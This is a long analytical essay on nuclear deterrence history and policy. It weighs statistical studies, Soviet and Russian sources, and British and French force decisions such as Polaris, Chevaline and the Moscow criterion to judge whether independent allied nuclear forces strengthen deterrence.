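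Leaders in real crises risk losing their own countries. *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior* (Asal and Beardsley, 2007) compared the level of violence in each international crisis with the number of nuclear states involved. Crises that involved nuclear states were more likely to end without violence, and the chance of full-scale war kept falling as the number of nuclear states rose.

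The count of nuclear states in a crisis does not distinguish allies from enemies. The Berlin crisis of 1961, in which the United States, Britain and France faced the Soviet Union, would get the same score as a crisis among four nuclear states that were all enemies. This weakens the finding's apparent support for second centres.

Governments also choose which crises to enter. If nuclear states stay out of disputes they expect to turn violent, the peaceful crises will include more nuclear states even if the weapons had no calming effect. The opposite bias is also possible, because the most dangerous disputes tend to draw in every major power.

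Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and tried to correct for two selection effects. They found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in using violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. In the terms of the break-even condition, tempting opportunities arose about as often as before, but adversaries used violence in fewer of them. States that were still developing nuclear weapons were more prone to crises, so a new decision centre may increase the risk of crises before it deters anyone.

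### Do nuclear-armed pairs avoid war?

Other researchers use a pair of states in a single year as their unit of observation, such as Britain and the Soviet Union in 1961. Such datasets can contain hundreds of thousands of observations, nearly all of them peaceful. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both states had nuclear weapons, but that militarised disputes and war were more likely when only one did. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's model, in which the dangerous pairs are those with only one nuclear-armed state.

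In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Bell and Miller disputed the finding that pairs of nuclear-armed states are less likely to fight a war with each other. They noted that earlier work implied such pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to do so. If a hostile pair without nuclear weapons fought once in a thousand years, a nuclear-armed pair would fight about once in 2.7 billion years. Half a century of history cannot support such an estimate.

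Figures of this size can appear when a category contains no wars. A standard regression selects the reduction in risk that best fits the data. If no nuclear pair has ever fought, a larger reduction always fits slightly better than a smaller one, so the estimate grows until the software stops.

The absence of full-scale war between nuclear powers is weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Counting one pair-year for each year that both states in a pair had tested a weapon, they formed 421 pair-years between 1949 and 2000, with no full-scale war. If every pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of war each year, and nuclear weapons made no difference, the chance of no war in 421 pair-years would still be 0.999⁴²¹, or about 66 per cent. Moreover, 131 of those pair-years belong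 to pairs within NATO, such as Britain and France, which were very unlikely to fight anyway.

With so few cases, the classification of a single conflict matters. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Researchers often define a war as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and Kargil was close to that threshold. If they count it as a war, nuclear weapons have failed to prevent war at least once.

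Bell and Miller used methods that they considered more appropriate and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars. The record is too thin to rule out the possibility that the weapons have no effect, but the result does not show that they have none. Bell and Miller also found that pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war. They explain this by arguing that states expand their interests after they acquire nuclear weapons. If so, a second centre could involve its allies in more quarrels even if it never came close to using its weapons.

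*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* challenges this second finding. It argues that Bell and Miller's result relies heavily on analysing every pair of states together, which treats India and Pakistan as comparable with, say, Bolivia and Nepal after adjustment for a few measured differences. With methods that allow for more variation between pairs, the evidence that nuclear weapons make states more aggressive weakens, and a robust deterrent effect appears.

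In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) think the results have been mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflict, in which states fight each other through third parties. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight this way. An adversary that avoids a direct attack on NATO may therefore look for other ways to fight, which a count of wars between states would miss.

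A related idea, the stability–instability paradox, is that two sides with secure second-strike forces may each feel safer fighting a conventional war. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, traces it to the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart in 1956 and to a later discussion by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. American strategists worried that this sense of safety would lead the Soviet Union to invade Western Europe, and many wanted any conventional war there to carry the danger of a nuclear one.

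In the model, survivable forces reduce the danger of pre-emption because governments can wait before launching. But if an adversary knows that every government is willing to wait, it may think it can seize territory without starting a nuclear war. A second decision centre, such as an independent Britain or France, makes the adversary less confident of this by restoring some of the risk of escalation that McNamara wanted to remove.

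### Does a nuclear-armed ally prevent attack?

Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, studied extended deterrence more directly. They identified 23 publicly known deployments of nuclear weapons abroad between 1945 and 2000 and tested whether the host countries were less likely than other states to be attacked. Hosting the weapons made no statistically meaningful difference, but states with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to be attacked, and alliances with nuclear powers deterred attacks far better than ordinary military alliances.

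This supports the claim that a British or French promise could protect an ally without weapons on its soil. But governments tend to station nuclear weapons where they expect trouble, so the greater danger there could hide any protective effect of the weapons. Nuclear powers may also prefer allies they already have strong reasons to defend, which an adversary might have left alone even without a treaty.

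Comparing countries that have a nuclear-armed ally with countries that do not can suggest that the first nuclear guarantee matters, but it cannot show whether a second or third adds anything. Norway, for example, has had a nuclear-armed ally since NATO was founded in 1949, so it is counted the same way before and after Britain and France acquired their own bombs.

Few countries have had a defence promise from Britain alone. Malaysia had a British defence agreement and no American one, and British nuclear weapons did not stop Indonesia from sending armed raiders across the border in Borneo from 1963 to 1966. But Indonesia had little reason to expect a nuclear response to the raids, so the case is a poor guide to whether the same weapons would have deterred a Soviet invasion of West Germany.

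### Two cases in one alliance

None of these statistical studies takes an alliance as its unit of analysis. The table shows how a British decision to acquire nuclear weapons would appear in each kind of dataset.

| Study | Unit of analysis | What changes when Britain acquires nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Asal and Beardsley | An international crisis | The number of nuclear states rises by one in every crisis that involves Britain, whichever side it is on |
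| Rauchhaus; Bell and Miller | A pair of states in one year | Britain forms nuclear pairs with the United States and the Soviet Union, and mixed pairs with non-nuclear states |
| Fuhrmann and Sechser | A state that others might attack | Nothing for a NATO member already allied with the United States |

Measuring the effect of a second centre would require many alliances facing similar enemies, some with one nuclear government and some with several. Britain and France are the only two clear cases of an additional centre, and they are hardly separate cases, because they tested their first weapons within eight years of each other, belonged to the same alliance, faced the same enemy and had the same American arsenal behind them.

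The evidence agrees with the formal models most clearly on survivability. Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, found that states with larger arsenals than their opponents tended to win nuclear crises. Higgins et al. recalculated the uncertainty in that estimate in *Survivability Not Superiority*, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant. They found that a survivable arsenal had a more consistent effect, but stressed that nuclear crises are too rare for firm conclusions. This favours a small force of submarines over the bombers that McNamara criticised. However, a state might win a crisis, in the sense of getting its way, while making war more likely.

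The statistical studies fit less well with the claim that risk first rises and then falls as nuclear weapons spread. Asal and Beardsley found less violence in crises involving nuclear states, while Rauchhaus found more disputes and war when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. The results may differ partly because Asal and Beardsley studied only crises that had already begun, whereas Rauchhaus also considered how likely a dispute was to begin. Nuclear weapons could make disputes more common but each one less likely to turn violent. However, Beardsley and Asal found that nuclear weapons had little effect on the number of crises.

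The record also sets a rough limit on the accident risk in the break-even condition. By the end of 2025, the five recognised nuclear states had held nuclear weapons for a combined 360 years, counting from their first tests, without a known unwanted launch. If each had run an independent risk of 0.001 a year, the probability of no such launch would have been about 70 per cent, so the illustrative figure used earlier is consistent with the record. At 0.01 a year, the probability would have been below 3 per cent, so a risk that high is hard to believe.

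## What Soviet and Russian sources reveal

Many Soviet and Russian statements about second decision centres were meant to frighten foreigners, win concessions or keep allied armies obedient. Secret papers that officers wrote for one another are generally better evidence than what they published.

### Public warnings and bargaining positions

Wolfe (1965), in *Soviet Commentary on the French ''Force de Frappe''*, surveyed for RAND the main themes of early Soviet writing on the French nuclear force. Moscow may have directed its warnings that France would suffer certain retaliation if it used its weapons at the French government, because it thought France might really fire alone. Or it may have directed them at French voters, hoping to persuade them that the weapons only made their country a target. Moscow would have had this second reason to issue the warnings even if it never expected an independent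 French strike.

A threat to punish France alone could also have weakened de Gaulle's trigger.

Soviet diplomats had more at stake when they asked for arms control agreements to count British and French weapons. *Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko, 2025), a report for the PIR Center in Moscow, traces this demand over half a century.

| Talks | Soviet or Russian position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
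| SALT I, on long-range weapons | Raised the British and French forces for the first time | Little discussion, as both superpowers were still building up |
| SALT II | Pressed harder before the Vladivostok summit of 1974 | Moscow gave the issue less emphasis after Leonid Brezhnev and Gerald Ford agreed on limits |
| INF, on intermediate-range missiles | Asked for both countries' forces to be included | Mikhail Gorbachev stopped pressing in 1986, after Washington accepted the "zero-zero" proposal |
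| Barack Obama's 2013 offer to cut deployed strategic weapons by up to a third | Linked further cuts to the inclusion of other nuclear states | No agreement |
| After both sides reached the New START limits in 2018 | Asked for British and French forces to count in any later treaty | Russia repeated the argument when it suspended New START in 2023 |

Zubenko concludes that Moscow often used the issue of British and French nuclear forces as a bargaining tool and did not realistically expect to get its way. This fits Gorbachev's decision to remove a class of American missiles from Europe rather than hold out for limits on those forces.

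The demand was at least partly serious, however. Zubenko finds that Soviet negotiators took the two arsenals into account when they worked out ceilings with the United States in SALT II and START I. British and French warheads therefore had some effect on how many weapons Moscow thought it needed. But this does not show that Soviet officials believed London or Paris might fire when Washington would not, as the uncertainty argument requires. They could have counted the warheads in a Western total simply because they expected Britain and France to fire in the same war as the United States.

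### A NATO run from Washington

The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Commentary on NATO Concepts for War in Central Europe* (1977) summarises Soviet officers' writings from the early 1960s about a possible surprise attack by NATO. In these accounts, American and British strategic forces would strike Soviet bomber and missile bases, nuclear storage sites, command centres and industry. This described Britain's role in the joint target plan reasonably well. The accounts suggest that Soviet officers took British bombers seriously as part of an American-led attack, but not that they expected Britain to attack alone.

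The CIA warned that much of this commentary was propaganda for the armies of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with Eastern Europe. Soviet writers also tended to attribute their own tactics to NATO. That habit matters when reading the most direct evidence on second centres, the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986). The agency released this secret assessment, with deletions, in 2024. It draws on open and classified Pact writings and on evidence from more than 100 exercises between 1970 and 1985 that featured nuclear weapons.

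Soviet and Warsaw Pact sources suggest that the Soviet Union and its allies did not distinguish American nuclear forces from British and French ones. Pact writers generally described a single chain of command. NATO's supreme commander in Europe, always an American, would ask the alliance's council for permission to use nuclear weapons. The council would decide case by case, at least early on, and the American president would give the final authorisation. On this account, neither the British prime minister nor the French president had a separate decision to make.

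Pact writers described British and French strategic missiles as longer-range versions of the Pershing II, an American missile based in West Germany, with the same types of target. They had plenty of information about NATO and regularly got the technical details of the British and French weapons right. The CIA thought they had projected Soviet command arrangements onto NATO, assuming that Washington would decide for its allies as Moscow would for the Warsaw Pact. In the mid-1960s, one Eastern European source had described France's distinctive view that any major European war would be a general nuclear war, but the CIA did not find this view discussed again in sensitive Pact writings.

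Pact planners expected the allies to disagree but thought the American president's view would prevail, which is awkward for the uncertainty argument. They noted that West Germany preferred to use tactical nuclear weapons promptly, to save as much of its territory as possible. The CIA thought they probably also knew that Britain favoured early use to save its army on the Rhine. But they expected the United States to be reluctant, since escalation could bring strikes on American territory. According to the CIA, this expectation contributed to their hope of delaying NATO's use of nuclear weapons. They were counting on American hesitation, the situation in which a second centre is supposed to matter most, and they apparently treated British impatience as pressure on the president.

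In the earlier example of three independent centres, the chance of at least one response was 0.49. A Soviet planner who mistakenly thinks only the president can decide will put it at 0.30. The extra 19 percentage points then add nothing to deterrence, but they still make nuclear war more likely if the attack goes ahead.

CIA analysts called the French forces a possible "unrecognized wildcard" and warned that if Moscow failed to recognise a French strike as independent, the other allies could be drawn into a nuclear exchange. They thought independent British strikes could have the same result, although British decision-making was more closely tied to NATO.

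Soviet leaders might have mistaken a French final warning with shorter-range weapons for the start of a NATO attack. Soviet doctrine held that the first massed nuclear strike could decide a war, and called for a pre-emptive strike once large-scale NATO use seemed imminent. De Gaulle's trigger might then have worked, but through a misunderstanding. Because Soviet leaders had not foreseen this misunderstanding, the prospect of it could not have deterred them.

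Pact exercises give some support to McNamara's fear of pre-emption. The Pact used nuclear weapons first in about a quarter of the exercises that the CIA examined, and in a substantial share of those cases it did so because NATO's use seemed imminent or unavoidable. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research centre, the Pact crossed the nuclear threshold at the same point in its exercises as NATO did in the 1960s. That left little time for London to decide while Washington hesitated.

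By the mid-1980s the Warsaw Pact seemed more willing to wait before using nuclear weapons. Its exercises from 1984 included simulated surprise conventional attacks by hundreds of NATO aircraft, many of them able to carry nuclear weapons, and the CIA never detected the Pact simulating a pre-emptive nuclear strike in response.

### Seven Days to the River Rhine

In November 2005 Poland's defence minister, Radosław Sikorski, showed reporters a map from a 1979 Warsaw Pact exercise now known as "Seven Days to the River Rhine". The scenario began with a NATO attack. The Independent's *Soviet plans to annihilate Europe revealed* describes red mushroom clouds marking Soviet nuclear strikes on Brussels, Antwerp, Munich and Stuttgart. Blue ones marked NATO strikes on Warsaw and on a line across Poland, intended to stop a second wave of Soviet troops. The scenario included no Soviet nuclear strikes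 on Britain or France.

The National Interest's *A Recipe for World War III* infers that the two countries escaped "probably" because they had independent nuclear arsenals. If so, the map would be unusually good evidence that second centres strengthen deterrence, since Belgium and West Germany had no nuclear weapons of their own and did not escape. But two other explanations are at least as plausible.

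Waldemar Wójcik, the head of Poland's central military archive, gave a political explanation for sparing French territory. France was outside NATO's military command, so Soviet planners may have hoped it would stay out of the war. Sparing it would then have been a way to discourage a government with its own nuclear weapons from using them. This cannot explain Britain's case, because Britain was fully inside the command structure.

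The scope of the exercise explains both omissions more easily. The New York Sun's *World War III Seen Through Soviet Eyes* suggests that the map shows a limited war game in which the troops halt at the Rhine. A report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, suggests that Moscow wanted to stop there to avoid overstretching its forces. The plan cannot have been simply to stop at the Rhine, because the map also shows an invasion of Belgium, which lies west of the river. But an exercise about a ground offensive in Germany and the Low Countries did not need to include every nuclear strike in a European war.

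The map gives a strong reason to think it leaves out some strikes. It shows NATO bombers flying from Britain over Bridlington and Ipswich on their way to the Continent. A Soviet commander already fighting a nuclear war would have wanted to destroy their airfields. Moscow could have assigned that task to long-range missiles and bombers, which did not have to appear on a map for Polish officers. In a note, the CIA (1978) complained that other analysts underestimated Soviet willingness to use such strategic forces within Europe.

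Historians also have to distinguish exercises from war plans. In *Commentary on Soyuz-75 and Shchit-88 Military Exercise Documents*, Kramer stresses that Soviet war plans stayed in Moscow and that the High Command would have sent its allies their orders when war came. Exercises had to resemble the plans to train soldiers properly, but they were only scenarios, so the Polish map cannot show whether Moscow intended to spare Britain and France.

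Documents from other archives give little sign that French territory was off limits. In 2000 the historian Petr Luňák found a 1964 plan in Prague. According to the Parallel History Project's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe Published* (2000), the plan was to take Lyon in nine days. The text, which the Wilson Center published as *Plan of Action of the Czechoslovak People’s Army for War Period* (1964), lists the French 1st Army among the enemy forces. French nuclear bombers were only just entering service, so the plan shows little about how Moscow regarded a mature French nuclear force. Whether it was a real war plan is also open to argument, since Kramer has criticised Luňák's later book for presenting exercise scenarios as war plans.

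East German files cover a period when France was better armed. *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s* (Heuser, 1993) found that Pact exercises long aimed to reach the Channel within a few days, so the halt in the 1979 scenario was not a general rule. One map is not enough to establish that fear of French weapons kept Soviet planners away from France, because that caution should have appeared in many exercises.

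### Did Soviet planners treat the forces separately?

Hoell's case for second centres assumes that Soviet planners had to treat the British and French forces separately. A careful planner should have done so, but much of the evidence about what Soviet planners actually thought comes from Western assessments, which disagree. In 1980 the British Ministry of Defence argued that a second centre made the alliance harder to predict. In 1986 the CIA's analysts found that Soviet military writers hardly noticed it.

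Soviet planners kept track of British and French weapons. They described the weapons' technical characteristics accurately, and Soviet negotiators allowed for them in arms control. They very probably had missiles aimed at British airfields and submarine bases too. But they would have done all this even if American crews had operated the same weapons under American orders. The separate planning that Hoell's argument depends on would have included, for example, a scenario in which Britain fired and the United States did not, or a decision to keep Soviet forces in reserve against France after a ceasefire with Washington.

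The CIA had no convincing evidence that Moscow expected France to enter a nuclear war under different conditions from the rest of NATO. This matters because its analysts could read secret military writings and were looking for signs of how Moscow expected NATO to begin a nuclear war. They could still have missed something, since they studied peacetime writings whose ideas might not have held up under the stress of war. They also admitted that political leaders might have held different views, although they thought this unlikely. Soviet diplomats did know that Britain and France had separate governments. Moscow proposed dealing with them separately on intermediate-range weapons, and in January 1986 Gorbachev called for eliminating British and French systems over five to ten years.

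The evidence therefore counts against Hoell's claim as applied to Soviet military planners in the 1970s and early 1980s, but much less as applied to the political leaders. A member of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, could have worried about Margaret Thatcher without reading a military study of NATO's chain of command. The war plans in Moscow, or frank testimony from the officers who drafted them, would be much better evidence than a Western agency's reading of Soviet journals.

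### What Russian military writers thought, 2010–2024

Russian writers have since drawn clearer distinctions between Britain and France. RAND Europe's *Evolving Russian perceptions of the British and French nuclear deterrents* reviews publications by Russian military experts from 2010 to 2024. The British Ministry of Defence commissioned the study through its Nuclear Deterrence Fund. The experts may not know what the General Staff plans, and some of them expect foreigners to read their work.

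The researchers found that Russian experts thought mostly about American nuclear weapons, although this was beginning to change. The experts regarded NATO as an instrument of American policy and rarely discussed British or French weapons as part of the alliance's deterrent. *Can More British and French Nuclear Cooperation Help Deter Russia?* (Wolford, Black and van Hooft, 2025), a fuller account of the study, concludes that Russia had not included Britain and France in its nuclear planning to a significant degree. This again counts against the complication claim, though publications are only indirect evidence of planning.

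Russian writers accepted that Britain could do enormous damage, and one wrote that the British force "guarantees unacceptable damage to any aggressor". But they questioned whether Britain could act without the United States. Oleg Prikhodko of the Russian Academy of Sciences argued in 2021 that Britain's need for American systems would tie it to American strategic interests for many years. In a 2017 article, a writer at Moscow's main diplomatic university suggested that acquiring the bomb in 1952 had done more to impress Britain's allies than to change the balance of power.

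Wolford and colleagues object that Russian analysts confuse industrial dependence with political control. They are right that London does not formally need Washington's consent, but a mistaken Russian belief that it does weakens British deterrence as much as a correct one would. And the Russian analysts may be making a political judgement that some Western experts, including Davis, share.

Russian writers considered France's nuclear force highly credible and politically independent, and noted that France develops, produces and modernises its own weapons. However, they did not see the force as a direct threat to Russia. French leaders had a reputation for being friendlier than British or American ones, and French doctrine seemed concerned with defending France. One writer remarked that President Macron was probably the only major European politician who did not publicly treat Russia as a pariah.

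An author at another institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences thought France could interpret its vital interests broadly enough to include its obligations to other countries. Wolford and colleagues infer that Russian military thinkers probably already believed that French weapons gave some protection to allies. This fits poorly with the evidence above, perhaps because the writers disagreed with one another. They may also have thought that France was able to defend its neighbours but unlikely to fight a war with Russia.

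### The more independent centre seemed less hostile

To Russian writers, therefore, neither Britain nor France clearly looked like a country that would respond after the United States had held back. They could imagine Britain in a war against Russia, but expected it to follow the United States. They thought France might act without the United States, but found it harder to imagine France acting against Russia.

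Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose Moscow puts the chance of an American response at 0.30. It thinks Britain would usually join the Americans, but sees only a 0.03 chance that Britain would act if they held back. It gives France the same 0.03 because it doubts that France would fight for another country. If the British and French decisions are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one response is 0.30 + 0.70 × (1 − 0.97²), or about 0.34. With three independent centres and allied probabilities of 0.15, it was 0.49. The allies now add about 0.04 to the American figure instead of 0.19, even though Moscow believes that both forces work.

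The combination is probably not a coincidence. France's independence extended to its foreign policy, which included a separate relationship with Moscow. Britain showed its commitment to Europe's defence by staying close to the United States, which also made its decisions look dependent on American ones. To look like an effective second centre, an ally has to persuade an adversary that it shares the alliance's disputes but can act without the alliance's leader.

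Looking unthreatening has an advantage, though, because Moscow has little reason to strike first at a France it does not regard as an enemy. Clearer French promises to defend Poland or Germany may better deter an attack on those countries, but they may also make France a more likely target in a crisis.

### Russian reactions since 2025

In July 2025 Britain and France declared at Northwood that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response by both countries. Their previous statement on the subject, at Chequers in 1995, had recognised only how far their own vital interests overlapped. Also in July 2025, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned that Moscow would take the cooperation into account in its political and military planning, and referred to the "aggregate potential" of the two arsenals.

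Soon afterwards Alexandra Ermina, who teaches at the Russian defence ministry's Military University, argued in the ministry's newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that France's willingness to protect others departed from de Gaulle's tradition of ambiguity. Wolford and colleagues see these responses as early signs that Moscow is reassessing both forces, especially the French one, and that the declarations can strengthen deterrence.

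Ermina's article is the more interesting of the two reactions because it addresses the main reason Russian writers had given for not worrying about France. Ryabkov had an obvious motive to stress the combined arsenal, because Russia has long wanted British and French weapons to count in arms control and, according to Zubenko, believes that further cuts with the United States alone would weaken its deterrent.

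His wording also suggests that Moscow may treat the two countries as one larger force, which could reduce the number of separate decisions it worries about. If Britain and France each had an independent 15 per cent chance of responding, the chance of at least one response would be about 28 per cent. If Moscow thought they would always act together, it would put that chance at 15 per cent, unless it believed the agreement also made them more willing to act. Two arsenals would still do more damage than one, but that benefit would come from the size of the joint force rather than from having separate decision centres.

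A change in Russian forces or doctrine would be stronger evidence than a minister's warning. In the clearest example so far, Zubenko links Russia's lowering of its declared nuclear threshold to the long-range conventional missiles that Britain and France supplied to Ukraine. This fits RAND's finding that Russian military writers consider long-range conventional strikes very important. The French deployments announced in March 2026 could provide a better test of how Russia responds to allied nuclear weapons. If French nuclear-capable aircraft begin operating from Poland, Russian planners will have to decide whether to prepare for a French strike that Washington opposes.

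## Were small forces expensive and prone to obsolescence?

Russian military writers now accept that British and French weapons could do enormous damage. In 1962 McNamara expected much less of small forces, and he was largely right about the weapons Britain had at the time. A nuclear force has to survive an attack on its bases and then get through the enemy's defences. Until 1968 Britain had nothing in service that could reliably do both.

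### From bombers to submarines

The Royal Air Force's first nuclear bombers, the Valiant, Vulcan and Victor, known as the V-bombers, entered service from 1955. They relied on flying too high and too fast for Soviet fighters to catch them. Soviet anti-aircraft missiles removed that protection, and in May 1960 one of them brought down an American U-2 spy plane flying higher than any V-bomber could. The RAF switched to low-level attack, to stay beneath Soviet radar, and gave some bombers Blue Steel, a missile they could release about 100 miles from the target. These changes delayed the bombers' obsolescence, but the crews still had to cross much defended territory, and a surprise attack could still destroy the bombers on their airfields.

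No Soviet defence of the period could have stopped Blue Streak, a British ballistic missile. But it would have stood in fixed underground silos, and its crews would have had to load liquid fuel before launch. Soviet missiles could have destroyed it on the ground unless the prime minister ordered a launch on warning alone. The government cancelled it as a weapon in April 1960, after spending more than £60 million.

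In 1960, officials preparing deterrent policy expected Britain's material strength to decline over the next decade relative to "giants" such as the United States and the Soviet Union, according to a paper in The National Archives' *British defence policy 1960* (1960). Buying from one of the giants was an obvious way to save money. The government chose Skybolt, an American ballistic missile that a Vulcan bomber could launch about 1,000 miles from its target. Skybolt would have kept the bombers away from air defences near the target, but their airfields would still have been vulnerable. When Washington cancelled it in 1962, the United States still had its Minuteman and Polaris missiles, while Britain had no other replacement on the way.

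Polaris, which Britain obtained at Nassau, largely overcame the objection that the British force was vulnerable, and with it McNamara's warning about pre-emption. The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968, and the UK government has kept at least one submarine at sea since April 1969.

The margin was thin, though. Officials calculated that Britain needed four boats to keep one always on patrol, and five to keep two out. The government did without a fifth, which in 1980 would have cost perhaps £600 million. Two were often at sea anyway, according to Hoell, but British planners had to assume that a war might start when only one was.

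Polaris also began to look dated before Britain had it. Harold Wilson's government agreed to keep the programme in November 1964. Within a couple of months, with the first British patrol still three years away, the Americans announced a more capable successor, Poseidon. According to a British Academy account, Patrick Gordon Walker wrote to Wilson from Washington that Britain's new weapon had been "consigned to the junkyard". However, a missile that was old by American standards might still deter Moscow if it could get through Soviet defences.

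### The Moscow criterion and Chevaline

In January 1962 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, judged that Soviet leaders would find the loss of 20 major cities unacceptable. It also thought that the certain loss of the five largest, including Moscow, would put the Soviet Union at an unacceptable disadvantage against the United States. Officials called this five-city standard the Moscow criterion. *Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013), a study of declassified files by a campaigner against nuclear weapons, shows that Polaris met it easily at first. In 1965 the Ministry of Defence expected one submarine to deliver 13 of its 16 missiles, enough to destroy Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities.

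Those figures took no account of missile defence. The Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow that used nuclear-armed interceptors to destroy incoming warheads. In 1972 the British Chiefs of Staff concluded that Soviet leaders had defended the places they valued most, so a force that could get through those defences could do unacceptable damage. They thought attacks elsewhere might also be enough, but that this would be hard to prove. The Moscow criterion now meant the ability to penetrate Moscow's defences.

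This reasoning made British weapons much more likely to become obsolete. A force that could destroy ten undefended cities would fail the new test if Soviet engineers improved the defences of one. The superpowers' 1972 treaty on missile defence helped Britain by limiting the number of interceptors, but it did not stop either side improving them. A British assessment in June 1973 put the chance that 12 Polaris warheads would get through at 45 to 88 per cent, with the lower figure based on extremely pessimistic assumptions.

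The remedy was Chevaline, an upgrade to the front end of the Polaris missile. British engineers hardened the warheads against the radiation from nuclear interceptors and spread them far enough apart that one explosion could not destroy several. They also added decoys to overload the defences. To make room, they removed one of each missile's three warheads. Parr (2013) argues in *The British Decision to Upgrade Polaris, 1970–4* that ministers chose this route over the alternatives for political as well as technical reasons, and that the Moscow criterion continued Britain's existing Cold War stance.

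The Chevaline upgrade to Polaris took 15 years and cost about £1 billion. Lord Jenkins of Putney put the original estimate at less than £450 million in a question to ministers (Hansard, 1982). Some of the increase came from the rapid inflation of the 1970s, since Hansard also records that the £1 billion figure combined money already spent with future costs at 1980 prices. The first Chevaline submarine went on patrol in 1982, two years after the government had chosen Trident to succeed Polaris. Polaris retired in 1996, so Chevaline was in service for about as long as it took to develop.

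Because of the delay, from 1976 to 1982 Britain could guarantee the planned damage to Moscow only when it had two submarines at sea. Field Marshal Lord Carver, the chief of the defence staff, recommended either attacking Moscow from the Mediterranean or targeting ten cities outside Moscow's defences instead. The ministry then suggested that five of those cities would be enough.

If five other cities were enough, Britain may not have needed the Chevaline upgrade. By 1977 Denis Healey, who had defended Polaris as defence secretary, was chancellor of the exchequer. He argued that the government should cancel Chevaline if it could do without the Moscow criterion. The foreign secretary, David Owen, also doubted the criterion. They and two colleagues ordered a study of it, led by the diplomat Sir Antony Duff. By June 1978 the study had found that threatening targets outside Moscow would be adequate.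 Sir Douglas Wass of the Treasury saw that this seemed to "call the requirement for Chevaline into question". Officials persuaded the prime minister, James Callaghan, to hold the report back, and he authorised another year's funding for Chevaline. Owen and Healey did not see the report until December.

The best argument for continuing the programme was that Moscow would notice if Britain gave up. Michael Quinlan, the ministry's leading official on nuclear policy, could accept a temporary gap while the Soviet Union knew that an improved missile was coming. He thought that cancelling the programme halfway would show Moscow that the weakness was permanent. This argument has some merit, but Britain had created much of the problem itself by judging its whole force against one heavily defended city.

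### How much damage is enough

Duff's study became part of the Duff-Mason report of December 1978, along with an analysis of possible weapons led by Ronald Mason, the ministry's chief scientific adviser. The report contained Britain's fullest reply to the claim that a small force cannot do enough damage to deter. It argued that the damage the superpowers threatened against each other was no guide for Britain, because the scale of deterrence was "related to the gains foreseen by the potential aggressor". Two years later, the ministry made this argument about a smaller prize public in Document 80/23.

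The report gave two tests of unacceptable damage. The destruction might outweigh whatever Moscow would gain by removing Britain from the world scene or taking its resources, or it might leave the Soviet Union unable to compete with the United States and China for a considerable period.

Duff's group offered several sets of targets that would meet these tests. The surest deterrent was a threat to government command centres, including bunkers, in and around Moscow. A threat to Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities ranked second. The least certain options left Moscow out and covered either ten other cities or 30 separate targets with one warhead each. For whole cities the aim was "breakdown", the point at which a city stops functioning. By 1978 planners set that point at severe damage to 40 per cent of the buildings, which would immediately kill at least 40 per cent of the people there.

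A study group in 1959 first planned to target 40 cities, which would have taken 44 one-megaton warheads and killed 38 million people. Its chairman thought the number of cities arbitrary and excessive, and ministers settled on 15 cities. In 1978 Owen proposed a much lower standard of one million deaths, because he doubted that Soviet leaders would risk even one major city for the limited prize of Britain. Quinlan thought the standard should be about ten times higher.

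The principle behind the Duff-Mason standard is sound, but it cannot be used to derive a specific number, and British officials tended to judge that a number they could afford was the right one. Quinlan later wrote that planners had mostly worked out what an existing or intended force could do and then considered "whether that sufficed". The choice of Trident followed a similar order, with an internal navy review favouring the missile in 1977, before Duff's group began work.

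Like Document 80/23, the report set its standard for an attack on Britain alone. In 1971 Hermann Bondi, Mason's predecessor, had thought that a severe threat to cities other than Moscow might protect Britain, but that a force protecting West Germany without the United States "must be evidently effective against Moscow". By his reasoning, a cheaper force that could not reach Moscow might be enough to protect Britain but not enough for a second decision centre.

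The test based on superpower competition has a different weakness. Losing four cities would cripple the Soviet Union as a competitor only if an undamaged United States was ready to take advantage. If the United States had withdrawn from European affairs altogether, the same losses would have mattered less. So Britain's standard for acting alone relied partly on American power, even if the United States never fired its own weapons.

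### France pays for independence

France started later and followed a similar sequence. Its Mirage IV bombers became operational in 1964 and numbered 62 by 1968. Like the V-bombers, they depended on airfields and had to get past Soviet air defences. In 1971 France added land-based missiles in silos, the kind of deployment Britain had rejected when it cancelled Blue Streak. French strategists thought the silos were still useful because an enemy could destroy them only through a large and unmistakable attack on French soil.

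France had three missile submarines in service by 1974 and six by 1985. From January 1983 it kept three on patrol at all times. Its force at sea was by then larger than Britain's, but its early submarine missiles carried only one warhead each. France introduced a submarine missile with several warheads in 1985.

France built its own missiles and submarines, although it received some American technical help in the 1970s. At its peak in the late 1960s, spending on nuclear weapons took up roughly half of the French military equipment budget. This supports McNamara's point that small nuclear forces would crowd out conventional ones. But France was also paying for the industries that let it keep replacing its weapons without American permission, so part of the money went towards being a separate decision centre.

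### Could Moscow's defences stop a strike in the 2030s?

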